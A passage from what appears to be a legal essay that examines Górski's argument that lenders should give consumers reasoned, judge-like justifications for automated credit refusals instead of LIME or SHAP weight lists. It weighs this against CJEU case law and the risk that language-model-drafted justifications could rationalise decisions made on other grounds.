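Górski nevertheless argues that the law should require justification for consumers. On this view, a list of weights from LIME or SHAP is a tool for developers, and a lender that sends one to a customer creates a "regulatory fiction", which complies with the law on paper but helps nobody. In earlier studies, lawyers were shown texts in which such methods had marked some words as important. They did not know what to make of them, because they were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument.

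Górski compares the lender to a judge, who has to give reasons. A Polish judge who relies on an expert can't just report that the expert decided the matter. Likewise, a bank that relies on a credit score should set out the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument for the refusal based on them. Górski reads the Consumer Credit Directive as already requiring this, since it mentions the significance and effects of the automated processing as well as its logic.

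The criticism of raw weights is convincing, and the CJEU agrees that a bare formula is not enough. But a lender can give an explanation that is neither a list of weights nor a legal argument, such as "A missed payment counts for more because you rent." The applicant would learn more about the refusal from that sentence than from a page on the aims of responsible lending.

The proposal would also let the lender describe the model's place in the wider procedure without explaining its inner workings. That would make the justification easier to read, but it could also make it easier to give a justification that doesn't match the real reasons for the decision. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications from the details of a case and the output of explanation methods, constrained by a layer of logical rules. A lender could easily produce a fluent argument that almost any refusal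 was prudent, even if the refusal was based on a false record that our applicant had missed a payment. Under the CJEU's ruling, the lender would still have to explain the principles it "actually applied", and the applicant could still ask to see the record.
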